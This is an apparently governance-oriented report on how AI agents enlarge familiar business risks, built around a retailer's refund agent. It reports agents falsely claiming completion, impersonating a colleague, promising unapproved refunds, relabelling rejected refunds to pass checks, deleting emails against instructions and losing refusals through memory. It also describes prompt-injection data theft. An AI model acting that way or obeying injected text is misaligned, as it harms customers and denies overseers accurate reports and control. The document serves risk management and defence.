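A control can also miss AI agents because they fall outside its scope. From 2011, federal guidance set out how American banks should manage model risk, the risk of losses from relying on a flawed or misused model, such as one that estimates whether borrowers will repay. On 17 April 2026, three federal regulators jointly replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

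The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. Suppose a bank's agent handles loan applications by calling a conventional credit-scoring model. The guidance covers the scoring model, but presumably not the agent's decisions about which figures to enter or what to do with the score. A reviewer who finds a complete validation file for the model could wrongly conclude that somebody had checked the whole process.

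The exclusion had some justification. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, notes that the old guidance dealt with individual models, each with a named owner and an independent validator. Agents, however, can work in networks, where one agent's output becomes another's input and an error spreads. The article says that regulators were right to remove a framework that did not fit, but that there is a danger in removing it without a replacement.

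Banks are still expected to control their use of agents, however. The same footnote states that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its controls for anything outside the guidance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this as meaning that the excluded tools remain subject to the general expectations on banks. Under another footnote, supervisors can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance is not itself enforceable, even for the models it covers, so the exclusion changes less than it might seem to.

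In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that regulators had also begun asking about AI in routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

Part of the gap closed in November, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests basing an agent's risk rating on the potential consequences, how much agency the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions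 may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. But the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

In April, the regulators also promised a request for information, a formal call for comments, on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, said this would come "in the near future". It was still planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's briefing. It doesn't appear in OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to 2 December, so the regulators probably haven't issued it yet, although the list covers only one agency.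 In September, they asked for comments on a separate document, proposed guidance about third-party risk.

Organisations other than American banks can have the same kind of gap in their own policies. The retailer's fraud policy might apply to "employees and contractors", and its software standard to "applications installed by IT". An agent that a customer service manager built inside the ticket system falls under neither. The team should look up how each policy defines the people and systems it covers, then check whether every agent in the inventory fits at least one definition. If an exclusion is deliberate and sensible, the register should show which other rule or control applies.

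An organisation can borrow from a rule that does not formally apply to it. The US guidance advises banks to consider the combined risk when several models rely on common assumptions, data or methods. This is also good advice for a retailer whose checking agent uses the same model as its refund agent.

### Where established security principles still apply

Some experts doubt that agents need much that is new. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. Similarly, under the OCC's framework, examiners should treat AI as something that can introduce, amplify or modify risks in existing categories, such as operational, compliance and credit risk, rather than as a separate risk category.

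The Replit case largely supports this view. Separating development work from live data and keeping backups are both long-standing practices in software engineering. Replit could have made the deletion much harder by applying the first of these to its AI agent, without a new theory of AI risk.

Least privilege also carries over well. It makes no assumption about the user's motives, understanding or speed. If the refund agent has no permission to pay suppliers, it can't pay them, whether the cause of the attempt is a misread email, a malicious customer or a change in the model. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework extends identity and access management to AI, and that banks may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of the attack surface, meaning everything that an attacker could try to exploit. Several other principles hold up for the same reason:

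| Principle | Applied to the refund agent | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least privilege | It can read orders but not change them, and can pay refunds but not suppliers | Bad refunds within its permissions |
| Separate environments | Staff test new versions on copies of orders, with no connection to the payment system | Behaviour that appears only with real customers |
| Blocking by default | The payment system rejects any type of payment that nobody has approved | Misuse of an approved type |
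| Independent logs | The payment system keeps its own record, which the agent cannot edit | Harm that occurs before anyone reads the record |

The right-hand column shows the limits of the argument. The refund agent needs permission to pay refunds, so even under least privilege it can pay $80 for an invented broken kettle as well as for a real one. With employees, the retailer relies on judgement, training and the fear of being caught to prevent false refunds. Security principles can limit which actions the agent can take, but the retailer still needs some other way to control how the agent uses the actions it is allowed.

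Companies may also need a new procedure for applying least privilege. They often give each job a standard set of permissions and review it a few times a year, which relies on the same assumptions about people and speed. An agent could instead get access for a single task. The refund agent, for example, might receive permission to refund one order, up to its price, and lose that permission once the payment goes through. Few companies would do this for every refund an employee makes, because it would take too long, but software can grant and withdraw the permission in well under a second. This would also stop the agent from splitting a refund to pay more than the order was worth. The agent could still split a $350 refund to avoid the approval, unless the payment system added up the payments on each order.

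## How autonomy enlarges familiar risks

Even an agent with exactly the permissions it needs can make the mistakes that employees make. It can refund the wrong customer, act on a false story or send someone's address to a stranger. The retailer's risk register already lists these risks, but their ratings date from when people did the work. The business owner and the risk function now have to rate them again, based on whether the agent makes each risk more likely, larger, faster or harder to detect.

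Evans and colleagues give four examples of amplified risks. Two are the travel agent that can also approve expenses and the provider that updates its model without notice. The third is an agent that reasons across HR, finance and operational data and may reach a sensitive conclusion that no single dataset would reveal. The fourth is that agents make chains of decisions faster than people can review them, which makes audits harder.

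These examples are realistic, but they don't tell a team how far to move a rating. That depends on how the agent enlarges the risk, and there are five main ways:

| What enlarges the risk | Familiar risk | What changes most | Example with the refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volume and speed | Error | Size and speed | Wrong refunds pile up before the Friday review |
| One flaw repeated across cases | Fraud | Likelihood and size | A false story that works once works for anyone who copies it |
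| Errors that accumulate over steps | Outage | Likelihood and detectability | An early misreading leads to hundreds of pointless calls to the payment service |
| Access combined across systems | Privacy breach | Likelihood and size | A stranger's email extracts another customer's order |
| Responsibility spread over several owners | Unauthorised commitment | Detectability | The agent promises a refund that nobody approved |

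The pairings are only examples. A repeated flaw, for instance, can cause honest errors as well as fraud.

### Volume and speed

A rough estimate of exposure needs three numbers:

Expected harmful actions = actions per day × error rate × days to contain

The time to contain runs from the first harmful action to the last, so it includes the time to notice the problem and the time to shut the agent down. Suppose the retailer reviews refunds every five days and stops any problem at once:

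| Who issues the refunds | Refunds per day | Error rate | Days to contain | Expected wrong refunds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One clerk | 40 | 1% | 5 | 2 |
| The agent, as accurate as the clerk | 2,000 | 1% | 5 | 100 |
| The agent, five times as accurate | 2,000 | 0.2% | 5 | 20 |
| The same agent, contained faster | 2,000 | 0.2% | 0.5 | 2 |

Even if the agent is five times as accurate as the clerk, it makes ten times as many errors between reviews. To hold it to two, the retailer would have to contain problems within half a day. If the average refund were $80 and the retailer recovered nothing, 100 wrong refunds would cost about $8,000.

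However, comparing the agent with one clerk is a little unfair, because the retailer would need 50 clerks to issue 2,000 refunds a day. At a 1% error rate, those clerks would also make 100 errors in five days. An agent with a 0.2% error rate is an improvement on the whole team unless its errors take more than 25 days to contain.

Comparing the agent with the team of 50 shows whether total losses are likely to rise. Comparing it with a single clerk shows how quickly the retailer must react when one decision-maker goes wrong. A clerk who starts approving bad claims affects 40 refunds a day, but a fault in the agent can affect all 2,000.

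The formula treats the error rate as constant and counts a $5 overpayment the same as a $200 one. The error rate is also hard to know in advance, but the retailer can shorten the time to contain by checking more often and making the agent easier to stop.

Checking every refund is probably impractical. At three minutes each, checking 2,000 refunds a day would take 100 hours, or more than 12 full-time employees. The Governance Institute of Australia also considers it impractical to review every decision an agent makes. It adds that people who review only the key decisions may struggle to spot an error from much earlier in the agent's work, or may end up approving decisions without scrutinising them.

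Wrong refunds are also a realistic concern. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models, the newest from mid-2026, partly on simulated customer service tasks. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common type of rule violation across all the models.

### One flaw, many cases

An agent that misunderstands a rule is likely to misapply it wherever the rule comes up. Fifty clerks doing the same work would make different mistakes. One might misread the returns period while another is too trusting, and each may notice the other's error.

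*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It tested agents three times on each of a set of analytical tasks. On one class of decision, 11 of the 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts, and the failures recurred across attempts, so asking an agent to try again would not have helped much.

*When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a case closer to the retailer's. A customer returning two orders asked for each refund to go to the payment method used for the other, or to the original payment methods if that was not allowed. The store's policy forbade the swap, but the standard agent tried it anyway, ignored the customer's second choice and said the return was complete. A version of the agent with an extra check before it changed any records explained that each refund had to go back to the original payment method.

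One such mistake is a nuisance, but if the agent handles every request of this kind the same way, thieves can use it to move money from a stolen card to their own. The retailer can prevent this with the fixed rule in its payment system that sends refunds only to the card the customer paid with.

False claims about broken goods are harder to block. A fraudster who invents a story has to try it on a different clerk each time, and clerks warn one another. If a story persuades the agent, the fraudster can post it online for others to copy. Even if the agent rejects a false claim nine times out of ten, somebody who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of being paid at least once, assuming each attempt is independent. The agent may treat each email as a new case, so the payment system needs to count claims by customer and by order.

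A second agent may be a weaker check than it appears, even if it runs on another company's model. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that models from rival developers fail the same tasks in the same ways, and that upgrading a model doesn't fix these failures. This is a vendor's blog post and deserves some caution, but if it is right, the retailer can't assume that using two suppliers gives it two independent checks.

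### Errors that accumulate over steps

Simple refunds take only a few steps. A disputed one might take 20, as the agent reads emails, looks up orders, checks a courier's records and calls the payment service. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the task fails whenever any step fails, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. At 99% reliability per step:

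- 20 steps succeed 0.99²⁰ = 82% of the time.
- 50 steps succeed 0.99⁵⁰ = 61% of the time.

An agent that looks almost perfect at each step therefore fails nearly two in five long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that the same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. With a 99% success rate per step, the chance of completing the whole task falls to one half after about 69 steps, compared with about 690 steps at 99.9%.

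The calculation assumes, not quite accurately, that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that models' accuracy per step varies over a long task, and that they may correct their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors a "useful null model", meaning a baseline for comparison rather than an established law. In one test it describes, agents ran a simulated vending machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong, and these rarely recovered.

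An average can therefore be misleading for the retailer, because most disputed refunds may go smoothly while a few turn into long sequences of bad decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate describes how a small flaw can make agents repeatedly replan and call tools until the systems they use run short of resources. A refund agent that keeps retrying a rejected payment could similarly slow the payment service for every customer.

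Checking and recovery can improve the odds considerably. Suppose a check catches and corrects errors before the next step, and the assumptions otherwise hold:

| Share of errors corrected | Success over 20 steps | Success over 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82% | 61% |
| Half | 90% | 78% |
| Nine in ten | 98% | 95% |

Kirgis (2025) reports, from an automated analysis of 2,184 agent runs, that agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could verify a possible solution. Part of the difference may arise because tasks with checkable answers are also easier in other ways.

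But an agent won't necessarily use the evidence it has. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model trace the errors in 95 failed runs by groups of agents. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. In 31% of all runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fixed it.

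In one reported case, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some files. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, they can't show how often agents notice an error and recover. Their results are still a reason to put the check outside the agent. They also found that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Restoring the agent also doesn't reverse any payment it has made, so the retailer should put its strictest check immediately before the refund goes out.

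### How reliable current agents are

Many headline figures are of little help in judging whether an agent will succeed every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a widely used measure of progress, gives the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete with 50% or 80% reliability. Either level would be too low for an agent that pays refunds.

Repeated runs are more informative. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found that, over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability gains were moderate in customer service and close to zero on open-ended research tasks.

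The study measures consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always gets the same result on a task scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results, the 15 agents' averages range from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so a buyer should read consistency alongside accuracy.

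They also found that most of the models handled technical faults well, but many were sensitive to wording. In a customer service department, two customers with the same cracked kettle might therefore get different answers because one wrote a clearer email.

Newer models also vary from run to run. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined 180 recorded passes on Terminal-Bench, a set of difficult computer tasks. In 68 of them, the agent failed the task at least once over five runs. The same was true of 21 of the 43 recorded passes by Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models tested. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, between 18% and 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail, depending on the model.

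These figures probably overstate the problem for refunds, which are usually shorter and easier than the tasks tested. The figures are also uncertain. When Sediqin and colleagues ran one model through two rounds of testing, results varied on 25% of tasks in the first round and 46% in the second, which used a subset of the same tasks. Still, an agent that handles a difficult case correctly in a demonstration may well fail on the same case a week later.

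An agent may also report success when it has failed. Sediqin and colleagues confirmed false claims of completion on 17 to 55 of the 97 tasks they could check, depending on the model. Some were mild exaggerations, and a false report doesn't prove that the agent "knew" it was false. But a supervisor who relied on the agent's summary would still have missed the failure.

### Combined access and prompt injection

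Most organisations keep some information in separate systems, and employees' limited access makes it hard to combine. An agent with access to several systems can combine it in seconds. For example, a customer might email the retailer that she can't return her kettle until she gets home from holiday on the 20th, and her order record contains her address. Neither fact is especially sensitive alone, but a burglar with both would know that her house is empty until then. A clerk could make the same connection, but only for one customer at a time.

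The larger danger is that somebody else can direct the agent. Prompt injection means placing instructions in material an agent reads so that it acts against its user's wishes. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and cannot always tell them apart. An email to the refund agent could contain a complaint about a kettle followed by a request for other customers' details.

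How much damage this does depends on what else the agent can reach. Three things make it costly in combination:

- **Private data.** The agent can read information that the attacker wants.
- **Untrusted input.** The attacker can put text where the agent will read it.
- **An outward channel.** The agent can send something out, such as an email, a web request or a payment.

An attacker has little to steal if the agent has no access to private data, and an outsider has no easy way to give the agent instructions if it receives no untrusted input. If the agent has no outward channel, the data stays inside the company, although the attacker might still get the agent to delete or change it. The refund agent has all three, since it reads order records, receives emails from strangers, and can send replies and payments.

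The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw that the security company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Copilot could search a user's work files and messages. If an attacker sent content with hidden instructions, Copilot might leak information without the user clicking on anything. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft fixed it, said no attacker had exploited it, and told customers they needed to do nothing further.

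EchoLeak is therefore no longer a threat, but similar flaws keep appearing. The Next Web connects it to two later ones: Reprompt, which Microsoft patched in January 2026, and SearchLeak. SearchLeak, which Microsoft has also patched, could expose emails and authentication codes, according to OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), a June entry in its AI incident database. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records another Copilot flaw, which let attackers extract data through a crafted link until Microsoft fixed it in August. These cases show that researchers could steal data this way, but not that criminals often do.

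The repeated patches suggest that a company shouldn't rely on the model to recognise every malicious instruction. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) argues that assistants with this combination need controls at each boundary, not only on the final answer. The retailer can't stop its agent from reading customers' emails, but it can let the agent open only the order under discussion and reply only to the address on that order. The sender of a malicious email would then mostly obtain information they already had.

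Combined access also makes a breach harder to detect. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that when an attacker works through a trusted agent, the audit log shows an authorised account taking permitted actions. In one of its scenarios, the attacker starts with a scheduling component in a customer support system and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Nobody had reviewed the component's access carefully, presumably because scheduling seemed low-risk.

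### Commitments that nobody approved

Companies have always had salespeople who promise too much, but the company usually knows who made the promise and which manager should deal with it. When an agent promises too much, the promise may result from several people's decisions. At the retailer, customer service owns the agent, finance sets the refund limit, IT runs the payment system and an outside company supplies the model. Each may have done its part correctly.

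Suppose the payment system blocks every refund above $200 that lacks an employee's approval. The agent could still tell a customer that a $500 refund is on its way, because the control covers payments and not messages. The payment system would have no record of the promise, so finance would see nothing wrong until the customer complained.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes tests of this kind. In one, a customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit. A wrong reply promises the refund or falsely says the agent has passed the request to the finance department. In another, a customer comments on a support ticket that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund. An agent that repeats the customer's claim in its status report makes it look like a company record.

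Whether such a promise binds the company depends on the case. The Governance Institute of Australia says that under Australian law, a transaction is not invalid merely because no human took part, but it must still meet the other requirements for a contract. The institute also warns that the other party may persuade an agent to accept unfavourable terms, and that incorrect statements to customers can breach consumer law even without a contract.

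Pressure from customers makes some agents break rules. *Concordat* (2026) tested a rule that an agent must get a customer's explicit agreement before changing a booking. When simulated customers pushed back, a standard agent using the model Haiku made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs. When software enforced the rule, there were no unconfirmed changes, but enforcement also meant that some customers who kept refusing to confirm ended up with a human employee.

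Many of the violations also did not show up in the results. In the first round of tests, the standard agent broke the rule in 13 tasks, but the benchmark gave it full marks for 8 of them because the final database was correct. A retailer that checks only whether the right amount reached the right customer could miss violations in the same way.

An error is hard to investigate if each team keeps only its own records. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a wrong payment that results from a chain of decisions by separate planning, retrieval and execution agents. In its example, fragmented logs make it hard to tell which agent caused the error. Failures between agents can also create new risks, even when each agent works as intended. The retailer should name one person responsible for the whole refund, including what the agent tells the customer.

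### When an agent reduces a familiar risk

Some risk ratings should go down. An agent doesn't get tired, and it has no friends to send false refunds to. If its error rate is lower than the clerks' and the retailer contains problems at least as fast, the exposure formula gives fewer wrong refunds for the same volume. The retailer can also fix a flaw by correcting one agent instead of retraining 50 people.

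The evidence that agents follow rules more reliably than employees is still thin. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke customer service rules much less often than older ones, but did not compare the models with human staff. In *Concordat*, Claude Opus 5.5 made no unconfirmed changes in a partial test of 20 tasks, even without the software that enforced confirmation. That is encouraging, but 20 tasks are too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent. The retailer should therefore measure its clerks' error rate before it replaces them, because it can't do so afterwards.

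The case that agents apply rules consistently is strongest when software can check the rule exactly, as with "refund no more than the customer paid". When a rule requires judgement, such as "refund if the damage seems genuine", the agent may be less consistent than an experienced clerk.

Logging is another possible advantage. A company can automatically record each of an agent's tool calls, whereas employees rarely record every screen they looked at before approving a refund. Wang and colleagues could trace errors to particular steps only because they had complete records of the runs. But the Australian Signals Directorate cautions that agents' logs can be enormous, repetitive and poorly structured. They can also be a legal liability, because a court may order a company to disclose them, as the Governance Institute of Australia notes.

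The retailer should therefore lower its rating for undetected errors only if it checks the logs. For example, a program could compare every payment with the order record and the agent's email each hour, and alert an employee when they disagree. That would cover all 2,000 refunds a day, while a supervisor reading a sample on Friday would see only some of them.

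## How an agent's behaviour changes after approval

Every risk rating depends on the agent continuing to behave as it did when the retailer tested it, but that behaviour may change. Behavioural drift is a gradual or sudden departure from the behaviour that an organisation tested and approved.

IMDA writes correctly that agents "adapt to real-time conditions", but an agent like the refund agent usually doesn't learn from each case as a new clerk would. The language model inside an agent is a very large set of numbers that the provider fixes during training, and using the model doesn't change them. Whenever the agent makes a decision, its software sends the model a block of text, known as the context, which contains the agent's instructions, the customer's email, the relevant records and the steps so far. The model responds to that text and retains nothing afterwards.

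A change in behaviour must therefore come from the text, from the tools and data around the model, or from a different model. (The agent may also answer the same request differently by chance, but it already did that when the retailer approved it.) In practice, there are five sources to check:

| Source of change | Familiar risk that grows | Control that should notice | Why it may not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
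| Replanning around an obstacle | Unauthorised payments | Payment rules and the log of rejected payments | The agent's next attempt may look like a routine payment |
| Loss of earlier instructions in a long task | Action without approval | A person's review of what the agent proposes | The agent has lost the instruction to propose first |
| Stored memory | Overpayment | The Friday review and customer satisfaction scores | Each refund looks plausible, and generous refunds raise the scores |
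| A provider's model update | Inconsistent or wrong decisions | Change approval | The retailer has changed nothing, so nobody files a request |
| Altered data or tools | Decisions based on wrong information | Change approval | The change is to a web page or another company's system |

Replanning and lost instructions usually affect one task, whereas a bad entry in the agent's memory, a new model or an altered data source can affect every later task until somebody corrects it.

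### Replanning around an obstacle

An agent may get round an obstacle in a way that defeats its purpose, as with a rejected refund. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is tasked with maximising a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots.

Suppose the retailer's payment system rejects late refunds unless the stated reason is "faulty goods". After the deadline, a customer asks for a refund on a toaster because he has changed his mind. The system rejects the refund, so the agent resubmits it as faulty goods and the payment goes through. The log contains one rejection, which is normal, and the payment records contain one refund that looks valid. To catch this, the retailer could have a program list every order where a refund was rejected, then paid after its details were changed.

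An agent that replans can also waste effort without breaking a rule. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a temporary subgoal can dominate the task, for example when a checking agent accepts only answers that are beyond doubt. The refund agent might keep asking for better photographs of a cheap kettle.

### Instructions that weaken or disappear

An agent can depart from an instruction that is still in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four AI models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent had a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, while emails and news articles pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit. The drift score measured how far the share of the budget invested in line with the agent's goal fell below the share in a run without pressure,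 so a fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2.

Averaged over 20 runs, agents given a simple instruction scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to maximise profits and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. A more emphatic instruction reduced drift significantly in every case.

It helped less when agents had to pursue a temporary goal first and then return to their main one. Three of the four models drifted substantially, more by omission (keeping stocks they should have sold) than by action. Arike and colleagues suspect that agents imitate their own earlier steps. Filling the context with a meaningless repeated word caused little drift, whereas examples of nonsensical replies caused more. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the explanation is right, a refund agent that has approved 40 claims in one session may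 be too ready to approve the next.

Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reran the simulation and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any of the newer models. But when these models took over a session in which the older GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the tests. These models are no longer the latest, so the exact results are out of date. A simple precaution when changing models is for the retailer to start the new one without the old one's history.

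A more basic problem with long tasks is that the instruction may disappear. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the context gets too long, the agent's software has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original and continues from the summary. This is called compaction, and it can also happen in shorter tasks. According to *Slipstream* (2026), the AI company Anthropic recommends compacting some workloads at only 5,000 to 20,000 tokens, or roughly 4,000 to 15,000 words.

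Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary of the conversation omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries were about six times as likely to omit instructions about how to work or what to leave alone as to omit descriptions of what to build. An agent can reread its files to check its progress, but such instructions often exist only in the conversation.

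More frequent compaction did not measurably change the quality of two models' work. A retailer that checks only whether the agent resolves complaints might therefore see nothing wrong. However, the rule count comes from only two programming tasks, and an agent may still behave well after losing a rule.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested whether agents still keep to their limits after compaction, which replaces their earlier context with a summary. Agents never broke the limits when they had the full context or a summary that included the limits. When the summary omitted the limits, agents broke them in 87% of cases. The study used areas of work where violations were already common, so the rate is probably lower elsewhere. But the results suggest that compaction is dangerous mainly because it can remove rules. Software can reduce this danger by adding the original instructions back after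 every summary.

### The OpenClaw inbox

A widely reported incident from February 2026 may be an example. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant agent that people use through chat apps. TechBriefly's *openclaw ai agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for meta director* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used it successfully on a test inbox for weeks before connecting it to her larger primary one. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". By her account on X, it deleted more than 200 emails anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

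Yue's screenshots support part of this account. Willison (2026) describes one in which the agent runs commands to delete emails in bulk while Yue asks what is going on. One command was to bin everything older than 15 February that was not on a "keep list". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes another, in which Yue says she had to kill all the processes on the machine, and the agent admits breaking her rule and promises it won't happen again.

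The reported explanation is that compaction removed the instruction. Çıtak (2026) writes in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* that the agent lost its safety constraints while processing a high volume of data. This is plausible, because a large inbox would fill the context much sooner than a small one. Salle and colleagues also cite the CompInt experiment, in which instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived compaction only about 17% of the time. It simulated compaction and used mostly models that anyone can download, which tend to be weaker than the best commercial ones.

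But the explanation is unproven. The public evidence seems to consist of Yue's own posts and screenshots. The summary the agent was working from would show whether the instruction was missing, but nobody appears to have published it. The agent's apology doesn't help, because a model can write a convincing confession without any record of what caused its actions.

Some later accounts present the case as better established than it is. The Governance Institute of Australia introduces it as "a study" and treats compaction as the cause. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) is an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, not an investigation.

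Whatever the cause, the approval rule was apparently only an instruction, like the code freeze in the Replit case. This weakness went unnoticed during weeks of success on a small inbox. Yue's first attempts to stop the agent were also messages to it. The retailer's stop button should instead cut off the refund agent's access to the payment system, which works even if the agent ignores every message.

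### Memories that turn one mistake into a habit

Many agents keep notes between tasks. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes persistent memory as a standard component of agents in commercial use. This memory stores past solutions, user preferences and reusable procedures, and the software adds relevant entries to the context of later tasks. This can save a customer from explaining a problem twice, but a bad entry can influence many later decisions.

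*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment close to the retailer's case. The researchers simulated a customer service agent that remembered its past cases and the ratings it received. They ran it for 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

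This was one simulation with an older model, so it can't establish how often such a collapse occurs, but it illustrates why a review every few months may be too slow. The retailer's existing checks might even indicate an improvement, since customers would be happier than before.

Memory can also weaken refusals. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, and it stored useful strategies from them. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Instructing the agent to treat memories as references and not as rules raised its refusal rate only to 66.9%.

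Research suggests that the content of an agent's memories matters more than their presence. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), biased memories led every model tested to choose worse settings when it called tools, even when only a small fraction of the memories were biased. Neutral memories did much less damage. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two slower problems. Repeated summarising can distort a stored fact, and an agent can store a clumsy workaround and keep using it. The refund agent would then keep using its "faulty goods" trick after the toaster case.

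*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that memory can become "silently authoritative" and recommends separate controls on writing, keeping, retrieving and deleting it. The retailer could let the refund agent store facts, such as a customer's preferred language, but not conclusions about which claims deserve payment. Each stored fact could also have an expiry date.

### Agents that retrain themselves

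Some agents, mostly experimental ones, change their own model by training it on tasks they have generated or on their recent failures. Shao and colleagues compared several models before and after such training and found that safety declined, even when the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. One agent that operated a computer stopped avoiding phishing websites.

In the models tracked over time, the decline was gradual, whereas the service agent collapsed suddenly. The decline was also hard to reverse. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%. The retailer can delete a bad memory, but a retrained model has no single entry to delete, so the most reliable remedy is to restore an earlier version.

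A supplier may also deliberately retrain an agent on customers' feedback. The retailer should ask whether its supplier does this and treat every retrained version as a new model.

### Changes made by providers and other teams

According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers don't always publish a list of changes when they update a model, and they retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. Even if an agent's instructions stay the same, a newer model may apply some of them more strictly or interpret an ambiguous phrase differently, such as "if the damage seems genuine" in the refund agent's instructions.

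An update can also remove a useful behaviour by accident. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined how AI models handle small tests that programmers write into a program's documentation. Anthropic's Haiku 3 preserved all of the tests, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 preserved them all. These are old models and the task is narrow, but a customer who moved from Haiku 3 to Haiku 3.5 expecting a general improvement would have lost this behaviour.

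*Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends suspending the agent after a provider's update until it has passed new tests. The retailer would then have to send 2,000 requests a day back to staff. It is probably more practical to keep the old version running while the new one handles a small share of requests, if the provider allows it.

A change in the data an agent uses can change its behaviour, even if the agent itself stays the same. In one of IMDA's case studies, the company Cyber Sierra built an agent that fills in security questionnaires. The agent made mistakes when its document store contained several versions of the same document, some expired. Cyber Sierra solved this by recording each document's version and expiry date, so that the agent used only current ones. The retailer has the same problem if last year's refund policy is still on its internal website.

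Tools can change too. Suppose a courier starts marking parcels as "delivered" when they reach a local depot. The refund agent would begin rejecting honest claims for missing parcels, even though its model, memory and instructions hadn't changed. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends restricting agents to approved versions of tools and checking those versions regularly. That works for software the retailer controls, but it wouldn't detect that a courier had changed what a label means.

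### Signs of drift

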